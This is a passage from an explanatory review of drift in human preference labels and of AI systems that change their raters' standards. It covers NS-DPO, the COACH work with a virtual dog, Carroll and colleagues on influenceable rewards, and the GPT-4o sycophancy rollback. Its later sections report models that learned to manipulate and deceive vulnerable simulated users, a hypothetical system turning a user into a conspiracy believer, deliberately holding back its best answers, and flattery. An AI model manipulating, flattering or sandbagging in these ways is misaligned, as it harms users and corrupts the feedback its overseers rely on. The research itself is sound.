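In one of the simulations, d is 8, T is 101 and the weights move a total distance B of about 3.1, so γ is about 0.94. A developer using human labels would have to estimate B, for example from anchor items.

The guarantee also assumes that the starting model's answers vary along every feature and that the trained model scores answers by adding up fixed features with adjustable weights. A fully trained language model learns its own features, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to it. Real projects may also depart from the assumption of steady data collection. The weekly batches for *Llama 2* grew so much that recent labels dominated the data even with no discount on older ones.

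### Tests with simulated drift

Son and colleagues first tested the method on artificial choices, with 20 labels at each of 100 steps. The true priorities stayed fixed for 33 steps, changed gradually over the next 33, and then stayed at their new values. Ordinary DPO performed worst. NS-DPO ranked more than 80% of new pairs correctly with any γ from 0.5 to 0.97, so γ didn't have to match the formula's value exactly.

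They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 language model on three datasets with artificial dates. In GlobalOpinionQA, which contains survey answers from different countries, they gradually replaced American opinions with those of Germany, Japan or Brazil, using only answers on which the two countries differed by at least 20 percentage points. In UltraFeedback, the reward model PairRM supplied the early labels and another, ArmoRM, the later ones. In the Helpful-Harmless dataset, the early labels favoured the more helpful answer and the later ones the safer answer.

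The table compares how accurately the trained models predicted preferences under the final standard. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Data | Simulated change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA | Gradual | NS-DPO above 60%, ordinary DPO around 55% |
| UltraFeedback | Sudden | NS-DPO above 50% throughout, and up to about 20 points ahead after strong, late changes |
| Helpful-Harmless | Sudden | NS-DPO ahead, with a larger lead when the change came later |
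| Helpful-Harmless | Gradual | NS-DPO more than 10 points ahead |
| UltraFeedback | None | About equal |

The experiments also included IPO, a variant of DPO, which had the same weakness under strong drift. Another baseline, tDPO, added the time step to each prompt so that the model could learn how preferences changed over time. This made little difference on GlobalOpinionQA. The test questions came from a step that never appeared in training, so the model may not have been able to identify which earlier steps were most relevant.

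No rater actually changed their mind in these tests. The team assigned dates to the UltraFeedback and Helpful-Harmless examples at random, so early and late labels covered the same kinds of prompts and answers. In a real project, the prompts and the models usually change too. Giving old labels less weight then also limits what the model can learn about the prompts that were common when those labels were collected.

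The simulated changes were also very large. In some UltraFeedback tests, the two reward models disagreed on every early training example. Son and colleagues report that NS-DPO matched ordinary DPO but did not beat it when the two standards disagreed on 70% of examples or fewer, except on Helpful-Harmless, where it was ahead at 70% if the change came late. People in the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues changed their answers far less often than that, and partly at random. The simulations therefore give little reason to expect discounting to help when human drift is moderate.

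In the Helpful-Harmless tests, the researchers also set γ using the date of the simulated change, which a developer may not know. This gives a γ of about 0.91 for a change at step 51 and 0.76 for one at step 81. A developer who knew the date could instead train only on the later labels, but the language-model experiments didn't include this alternative.

### Which kinds of change it suits

NS-DPO suits reprioritization if the developer wants the model to follow raters' newest priorities. It can also help after reconceptualization. For example, if raters only recently began to mark down stock phrases, NS-DPO gives less weight to the early choices that ignored them. But it also discounts what those choices show about accuracy or tone, which may still be valid.

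Discounting older preferences does not help with recalibration, because a shift in strictness that applies equally to both answers already cancels when raters compare them. The Chatbot Arena ranking held steady in 2024, so discounting the older votes from that year would only have made the ranking less precise.

If preferences haven't changed, a γ of 0.95 over 100 steps makes the standard error of an average about 1.6 times as large as with equal weights. Son and colleagues found no loss of accuracy in their test without drift, but a reward model supplied the labels. It gives the same text the same score every time, so its labels probably had much less random inconsistency to average out than human labels do.

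A discount can also amplify a temporary influence on the raters. In the earlier example of stressed raters, based on the hypothesis by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, a fifth of the labels raised the share of emotionally validating answers from 50% to 53%. If those labels all came from the last 20 of 100 steps, a model trained with γ = 0.95 would learn a share of about 60%, a distortion of about 10 percentage points instead of 3. Son and colleagues mention a possible extension in which the weights centre on an earlier date and decline in both directions. A developer could use it to aim for the standard raters held before the stress began.

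NS-DPO applies the same discount to every rater and topic, so when only some users change their preferences, it also reduces the weight of old labels from those who haven't. *PEARL* (2026) addresses this problem with selective forgetting. In one simulation, 75% of users gradually reversed their preferences over three rounds of training and then held them steady. By the tenth round, PEARL's average reward was 3.6 points above that of the Greedy baseline, though this drift was also artificial.

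Discounting older labels can also underweight a topic. If most of a project's medical questions date from its first months, most of its medical labels lose weight even if nobody's view of good medical advice has changed. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of methods for updating language models, therefore treats preference change as a decision about which values to preserve and which to update, with weighting by date as only one of the tools.

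### Windows and change points

A sliding window gives full weight to recent labels and none to older ones. In the artificial test by Son and colleagues, a window of 33 time steps, exactly the period since the priorities had settled, eventually reached about the same accuracy as NS-DPO but needed more training steps. A window of ten time steps also did well in the end but trained more slowly, and windows that included many labels from before the change did worse. A discount reduces the influence of old labels gradually, so a poorly chosen discount rate does less harm than a poorly chosen window length.

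If a standard changes suddenly, for example after a rater training session, change-point detection may work better than either. It estimates the date when the data began to follow a different pattern. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes detecting a change from responding to it, and describes earlier work that used the detected date to choose which data to learn from. With human labels, the detector should monitor anchor items. Otherwise a new model or a harder set of prompts could set it off, and the developer would discard labels that were still valid.

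Neither a window nor a change point suits preferences that return. With weekly steps and a discount factor γ of 0.95, last December's labels have 7% of their original weight by this December. *Bandits for Efficient Experimentation* (2026) found that a discounted method handled both gradual and periodic drift in synthetic tests, but the method kept receiving new feedback as preferences changed. A model trained once on stored labels gets no new feedback, so it can't relearn what the discount has removed.

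To choose between such options, a developer could hold back the newest labels and see which option, such as which value of γ, predicts them best. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) studied a related choice in pretraining, when a language model learns from large amounts of ordinary text. It compared a model trained only on recent text with one trained on all the text so far, and evaluation on the most recent year's data picked the better model in 97% of cases. The best balance depended on the subject, and the study doesn't recommend discarding old data. However, testing on the newest preference labels would also favour a short window if the latest raters were merely tired.

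### Giving the reward model the date and the rater

A reward model can keep old labels at full weight and include terms for the period in which each label was collected. For absolute scores, this can be one number per month for the raters' leniency, like the monthly shifts that Chen and colleagues subtracted on Arena. The correction works only if the shift is the same for all items and some items are rated in more than one period.

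If priorities change, the weights need period terms too. For example, a model could learn one general weight for brevity and a small adjustment for each month. With little data, it should keep the adjustments close to zero or to the previous month's values, as Uto's model does for examiners' severity. Terms for individual raters would help distinguish a change in people's priorities from a change in who is rating, provided the same people work in several periods.

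*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proposes a reward model that infers current preferences from a few recent examples, without retraining. The study found that choices alone were not enough for this, and proved that adding response times could solve the problem. A quick choice often means a strong preference, but a tired rater may also choose quickly, so the model could overestimate how strong that rater's preference is.

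### Comparing scores given seconds apart

*Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) uses time differently. It turns scores into comparisons, but compares each moment only with others in the same five-second window, because the researchers suspected that people's standards shifted within a session. If someone becomes stricter over several minutes, the comparisons within each window barely change. Each window of ten scores gives 45 pairs, and differences smaller than 5% of the scale count as ties. Ji and Chen tested the method on real feedback from fifty people, who watched AI agents learn three games and scored them continuously for five or ten minutes per game.

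For the 15 people who did best on cognitive tests, agents trained on these comparisons did better in all three games than agents trained to predict the raw scores. Removing the five-second limit made the results worse. With all 50 people, however, the method did slightly worse than score prediction in one game. Letting the 50 separate reward models vote on each comparison gave the best results for both groups.

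These results support comparing scores that people gave close together, but they don't establish that standards had drifted. Ji and Chen's evidence for drift is that similar moments received very different scores at different times, which random inconsistency could also explain. Their method also can't remove every kind of change. In their example, people first reward an agent for exploring and later expect it to head for the target. Because their priorities have changed, comparisons from early and late windows would still contradict each other.

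### When changed preferences look like errors

Another group of methods assumes that some labels are wrong. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) describes several such variants of DPO. If the estimated error rate is 10%, cDPO treats each choice as 90% certain instead of 100%. rDPO adjusts the loss to offset the expected errors, and ROPO gives uncertain labels less weight and filters out labels that seem wrong.

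Like the method by Xu and colleagues, these variants can treat a recent change of mind as an error. If raters reversed a preference ten steps ago in a 100-step project, the new labels are 10% of the data and contradict the other 90%. A filter that doesn't use dates could remove the labels that NS-DPO would emphasize. Keswani and colleagues therefore recommend reweighting for legitimate changes and noise-robust training for random ones, so the developer has to know which kind of change has occurred.

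### Checking against real, dated preferences

No published study seems to have tested NS-DPO on comparisons from raters known to have drifted. A developer could run such a test on the kidney data by training on each person's earlier sessions with several values of γ and checking which value best predicts the last session. The gain would probably be small, since the errors of ordinary models rose by only a few percentage points as their training data aged.

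Other real records show change over time, but not necessarily changed preferences. *WASP* (2026) compared product reviews and research abstracts by the same person. The average similarity was 0.488 for texts written less than a week apart and 0.469 for texts written 7 to 30 days apart, but people may have been writing about different things. *WASP* also includes a test built from film ratings, in which a later update reverses some preferences, confirms others and leaves the rest unmentioned. A model should keep the unmentioned preferences, but discounting by age alone would weaken them.

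*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) uses a more direct check. It trains one model on preferences from all years and another only on those up to a cutoff, then tests both on later items. If the second model does worse, the preferences it was trained on may be out of date. But it was also trained on fewer examples, so a fair comparison would give both models the same number.

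Relabelling a sample of old comparisons can show whether they need less weight. For comparison, the developer needs to know how often people change their answers over a few days, when their standards have had little time to shift. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer again in 73.9% of cases where they had first called it "much better" and in 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better".

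Suppose raters repeat 400 clear choices after three days and agree with themselves 74% of the time, then repeat another 400 after a year and agree 64% of the time. The ten-point difference is about three times its standard error, so something has probably changed. If most of the changed choices switch from the longer response to the shorter one, raters' priorities have probably shifted, and the developer can give old labels less weight where length affects the choice. If agreement after a year is still about 74% and the changes have no common direction, the old labels can keep their full weight.

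## Systems whose behaviour changes their raters

Raters sometimes change partly because of the model in training. They may judge an answer against what they have come to expect from the model, or gradually adopt its opinions. Methods that discount or relabel old preferences assume that people change for reasons unrelated to the model.

### Trainers who praise improvement

Robotics researchers met this problem before chatbots were common. They studied robots and programs that learn from the praise or criticism of a person watching them act. In several earlier studies, trainers gave less feedback as the learner improved. Fatigue was one possible explanation. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested another, that people judge an action relative to the learner's usual performance.

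Online workers trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green, an "alright" dog took an unnecessarily long detour around it, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. After each move, participants set a slider between −50 and 50, labelled with punishments such as scolding and rewards such as treats.

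The researchers had programmed the dog in advance to behave in one of the three ways for two rounds, then take the "alright" route in the third. The table shows how participants scored its first move in that round, which was the same for everyone.

| Dog's behaviour in the first two rounds | Average score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

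People tended to reward the detour if the dog had previously walked through the green, and to punish it otherwise. Tiredness probably doesn't explain the difference, because everyone had trained the dog for the same number of rounds.

However, participants judged more than improvement, and probably also compared the move with the best route. If they had judged improvement alone, a dog that repeated its usual detour should have scored about zero, and the dog that had got worse should have scored lowest. Instead, the groups rating these two dogs both gave negative scores, which didn't differ significantly.

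### Feedback as an advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues model this kind of feedback with the advantage function, a standard tool in reinforcement learning:

advantage of an action = expected reward after that action − expected reward from the learner's usual behaviour

Suppose the bad route is worth 0, the detour 6 and the shortest route 10. The detour has an advantage of 6 for a dog that always takes the bad route, but −4 for a dog that always takes the shortest one. Praise for the shortest route also fades as the dog learns. If the dog takes it half the time and the bad route otherwise, its usual reward is 5, so the shortest route has an advantage of 5. Once the dog takes it 90% of the time, its usual reward is 9 and the advantage falls to 1.

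The COACH algorithm uses each piece of feedback to make the latest actions more or less probable. Faint praise causes a small change, which suits a learner with little left to improve. Changes in the trainer's reference level do no harm on average, because they shift the feedback for every action in a situation equally, and the algorithm responds to differences between actions. Similarly, a rater's severity cancels out when they compare two answers, because it affects both equally.

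An older algorithm, TAMER, instead learns to predict a fixed amount of feedback for each action. MacGlashan and colleagues constructed a case where this fails. They used many quick rewards to teach a robot to stay still when it saw a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed, but after a single reward for staying it drove off. That reward was much weaker than the earlier burst, so TAMER lowered its estimate for staying below its estimate for driving. Under COACH, any reward for staying makes staying more likely.

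A reward model trained on stored scores has the same weakness as TAMER if users' standards rise as the language model improves. COACH doesn't solve this, because old feedback was given relative to an earlier level of performance. For example, past praise for taking a detour would mislead a dog that already takes the shortest route.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) adapted COACH to deep neural networks. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proved that a variant converges if people's feedback equals the advantage. The feedback from the participants who trained the virtual dog didn't meet that condition exactly.

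### Rewards that the system can alter

The dog's trainers changed their reference level but kept the same goal. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) consider what happens if a system can change people's goals too.

In the usual model of reinforcement learning, one fixed reward function scores each action a system takes. Carroll and colleagues add a person's "cognitive state", which includes anything that affects how they evaluate the system, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change the person's state.

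In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first, Bob scores doing nothing at +10 and conspiracy theories at −100. If the system shows him conspiracy theories, he becomes a believer at the next step, and then scores them at +100 and doing nothing at −100. If the system stops, he returns to his original state. The table adds up the scores over ten steps.

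| System's behaviour | By original Bob's standard | By the believer's standard | By Bob's standard at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always does nothing | +100 | −1,000 | +100 |
| Always shows conspiracy theories | −1,000 | +1,000 | +800 |

If training maximizes Bob's score at each step, the system should turn him into a believer. Influencing him loses 100 points on the first step and gains 100 on every later one. Over two steps, influence totals 0 and doing nothing totals 20, but over three steps, influence totals 100 and doing nothing totals 30.

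### Eight candidate standards

A developer therefore has to decide which version of a person should judge each step. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers and find problems with all of them. The next table shows the best behaviour under each answer for Bob and for Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI assistant could motivate Derek to become one, but he would then hate being a poet.

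| Whose standard judges each step | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|
| The person as they are at that step | Influence | Do nothing |
| The person as they are at the end | Influence | Influence until the last step |
| The person as they were at the start | Do nothing | Influence |
| One privileged version, chosen by the developer | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| The person as they would have become without the system | Do nothing | Influence |
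| The person at that step, but the system may not alter how they develop | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| The person at that step, with no regard for later steps | Do nothing | Influence |
| Every version, each of which must find the result at least as good as inaction | Do nothing | Do nothing |

Judging by the final standard makes influence even easier to justify, because the original Bob's objection never counts. Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary RLHF to this objective because people rate an answer after reading it. If an answer misleads or flatters a rater into approving of it, training rewards that answer.

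Using the initial standard protects Bob but harms Derek, who ends up with a life he hates because he once wanted it. It can also prevent people from changing. A therapy chatbot trained on a client's initial standard might keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that the client would otherwise have come to question, and if Bob were already a believer when training began, the system would keep him one.

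A privileged standard works if the developer chooses the right one, but the developer can't tell which that is from the scores. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with the example of Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she dislikes while she is tired but wants once she has energy. Her scores for the nudge are identical to Bob's for the conspiracy theories. Many people would want the system to nudge Diana but leave Bob alone, and no rule based only on the scores can recommend both. The developer also needs to know whether the change would be legitimate or arbitrary.

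The two rules under which the system does nothing in both examples are safe but restrictive. They would never let the trainer nudge Diana, yet many useful systems, including tutors and therapy chatbots, are meant to influence people. The last rule allows influence that every version of the person accepts, but the more those versions disagree, the less the system can do.

Looking fewer steps ahead removes the incentive to influence Bob, but it can favour clickbait, which earns a high score immediately and reduces the user's trust later. A system that plans further ahead would avoid clickbait if the loss of trust lowered its later scores.

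### When influence pays

These examples depend on invented numbers. If the believer had scored conspiracy theories at only +5, less than the +10 that the original Bob gave for doing nothing, influence would never have scored higher than doing nothing under his current standard. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for simple cases in which a person can change once and can't change back. Influence becomes the best strategy over a long enough period if the changed person gives higher scores on average than the original person ever would. If better answers make people stricter, as may have happened on Chatbot Arena, a system could in theory earn higher absolute scores over a long period by holding back its best answers.

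Adding up the scores also assumes that +100 from the believer outweighs −100 from the original Bob by the third step. Carroll and colleagues point out that philosophers dispute such comparisons between a person's earlier and later selves.

An incentive also matters only if training can act on it. If developers score each answer separately, training doesn't reward the model for changing how a rater will judge later answers, though it can still reward flattery in the current one. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users and found that the models reliably learned manipulative or deceptive tactics. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to target them and behaved appropriately with the rest. This is evidence that training can exploit users'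 existing weaknesses, but not that it changes real people's standards.

### Learning a bias from an AI system

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, measured whether contact with a biased AI system changes people's own judgments. They first showed 50 people groups of twelve faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were more sad or more happy on average. Half the groups were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

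The researchers trained a neural network on these answers, and it answered "more sad" 65% of the time on new groups. The likely reason is that people's answers were noisy. If 53% of the training answers are "sad" and nothing else about them is predictable, a network does best by always answering "sad", which is right 53% of the time. When the researchers trained the network on random answers with this slight imbalance, it answered "sad" every time. When they trained it on accurate answers with the same imbalance, it didn't amplify the bias.

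A new group of 50 people then judged faces alongside the network. On each trial, they gave their own answer, saw the network's answer and could change theirs. The measurement used only their first answers, so they couldn't have copied the network's answers about the same faces. Before working with the network, they had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time.

Glickman and Sharot ran three more groups of 50 to separate the effect of the answers from the effect of knowing they came from an AI system.

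| Source of the answers | What participants believed | "More sad" first answers, first to last block |
|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 50.7% to 61.4% |
| AI | Human | 50.5% to 55.3% |
| Human | AI | 49.0% to 54.6% |
| Human | Human | No significant trend, 51.5% on average |

So the network's stronger bias and people's belief that they were working with AI both seem to have contributed. In rater terms, this looks like recalibration, because people judged faces with the same balance of expressions as sad more often than before.

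Glickman and Sharot tested only one round of the feedback loop. They didn't train a second network on the shifted answers, so it is unclear whether the bias would keep growing.

In another task, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots went right. When they worked with an algorithm that overestimated this percentage by about 25 points, their own estimates rose by 2 points. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points, so AI influence can also improve judgment. People believed the accurate algorithm had affected them more, although the effects were about equally large. Asking labellers whether an AI system has influenced them may therefore fail to reveal the influence.

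The effect also appeared with Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. Its pictures of financial managers showed white men 85% of the time. After seeing these pictures, people chose a white man as the most likely financial manager in 38% of cases, up from 32%. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no significant change.

Some labelling projects show labellers an AI system's suggested score. Asking them to record their own score first prevents direct copying, but the faces experiment suggests that their scores may still move towards the system's over time. Projects could check for this by giving the same anchor items to labellers who see the suggestions and to others who don't.

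### Effects that last for weeks

Glickman and Sharot left open how long such changes last. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that people's moral judgments were still different 14 to 16 days after short conversations with a chatbot. The study recruited only 54 people from one university, and 47 completed the follow-up.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had a much larger group of 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the internal activity of one language model to produce versions with different degrees of relationship-seeking behaviour towards the user, such as humour and simulated emotion. Each participant kept the same version throughout.

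After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 0–100 scale, than the versions that avoided relationships. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Engagement ratings had fallen by 0.17 points per session for the relationship-seeking versions and risen by 0.19 for the others. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed between the versions, and the difference didn't change significantly.

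The lower ratings could be accurate rather than a sign of response shift. The versions stayed the same, but a joke that is engaging on the first day may be less engaging on the twentieth. The result matters for training either way, because Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences, which developers typically use for training, overestimate people's long-term approval of relationship-seeking behaviour.

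These versions became less appealing, but signs of attachment grew. People with a relationship-seeking version reported about 6 points more sadness on average when conversations ended, and this difference widened over the month. Yet the researchers found no discernible benefit to mental or social health. Long-term feedback can therefore give opposite results depending on the question. Over time, asking how engaging the chatbot is would favour relationship-seeking versions less, while asking whether users would miss it would favour them more.

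Contact with AI may also change how people judge the alternatives. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their emotions with an AI system were more likely to choose AI over a human for their next conversation. They chose immediately afterwards, so the preference might have been brief. The researchers followed up with a month-long study in collaboration with OpenAI. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports the effect in its title, based on a study with twelve sessions over three weeks. Sycophantic AI flatters users or agrees with them too readily.

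*Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarizes a related finding from a 2026 *Science* article by Cheng and colleagues. Sycophantic answers made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict, but increased their trust in the AI system and their preference for it. A developer who looked only at user approval would have counted these answers as an improvement.

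### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it was too sycophantic. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gave more detail. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside memory changes and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believed that user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI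 didn't publish an experiment isolating the effect of the thumbs-up data.

An added signal can change which answer scores higher even if nobody's standard changes. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below a frank one, and users' ratings score it 2 points above. If users' ratings make up 20% of the total, the flattering answer is behind by 0.4 points (0.8 × −1 + 0.2 × 2). At 40%, it is ahead by 0.2.

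The checks before release also relied partly on immediate approval. In small trials, users seemed to like the new model, and it did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

The case shows that OpenAI relied too heavily on immediate approval, but it doesn't measure drift in users' standards. The statements don't compare the same users' judgments of the same answers over time, and the update was in full use for only a few days.

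OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when user trials looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to expert testers and sometimes let volunteers try models before release. It planned to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily in training.

Measuring long-term satisfaction should expose flattery that users tire of or come to regret. But if a model has changed what users want, their later satisfaction reflects the changed standard, as it does when Bob becomes a believer. The longer the period that training takes into account, the more opportunity the model has to increase its reward through such influence.

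### What developers have said since

Later public statements have focused more on measuring sycophancy than on how much user ratings should count in training. According to Georgetown Law (2025), OpenAI promised to work with mental health professionals to define harmful responses, measure them, validate its approach, reduce the risks and keep measuring. In October 2026, the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus reported in *Egy korszak véget ér* that OpenAI was placing more emphasis on ChatGPT contradicting users when there was good reason to.

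Anthropic has measured sycophancy without asking users whether they were satisfied. Its 2026 report *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, quoted by the software developer Willison, used an automatic classifier to assess whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of conversations seeking personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. If users come to like flattery, their approval doesn't directly change these figures, but someone still has to check that the classifier's standard for proportionate praise is reasonable.

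Neither kind of measurement shows whether a model changes its users' standards. A developer could test this by randomly assigning volunteers to use a flattering model or a frank one for a month, then asking both groups to choose between the same stored pairs of flattering and frank answers. If 60% of the flattering model's users and 50% of the frank model's users preferred the flattering answer, with 1,000 people in each group making one choice each, the ten-point difference would be more than four times its standard error. Repeating the test a month after everyone had returned to the same model would show whether the change lasts.
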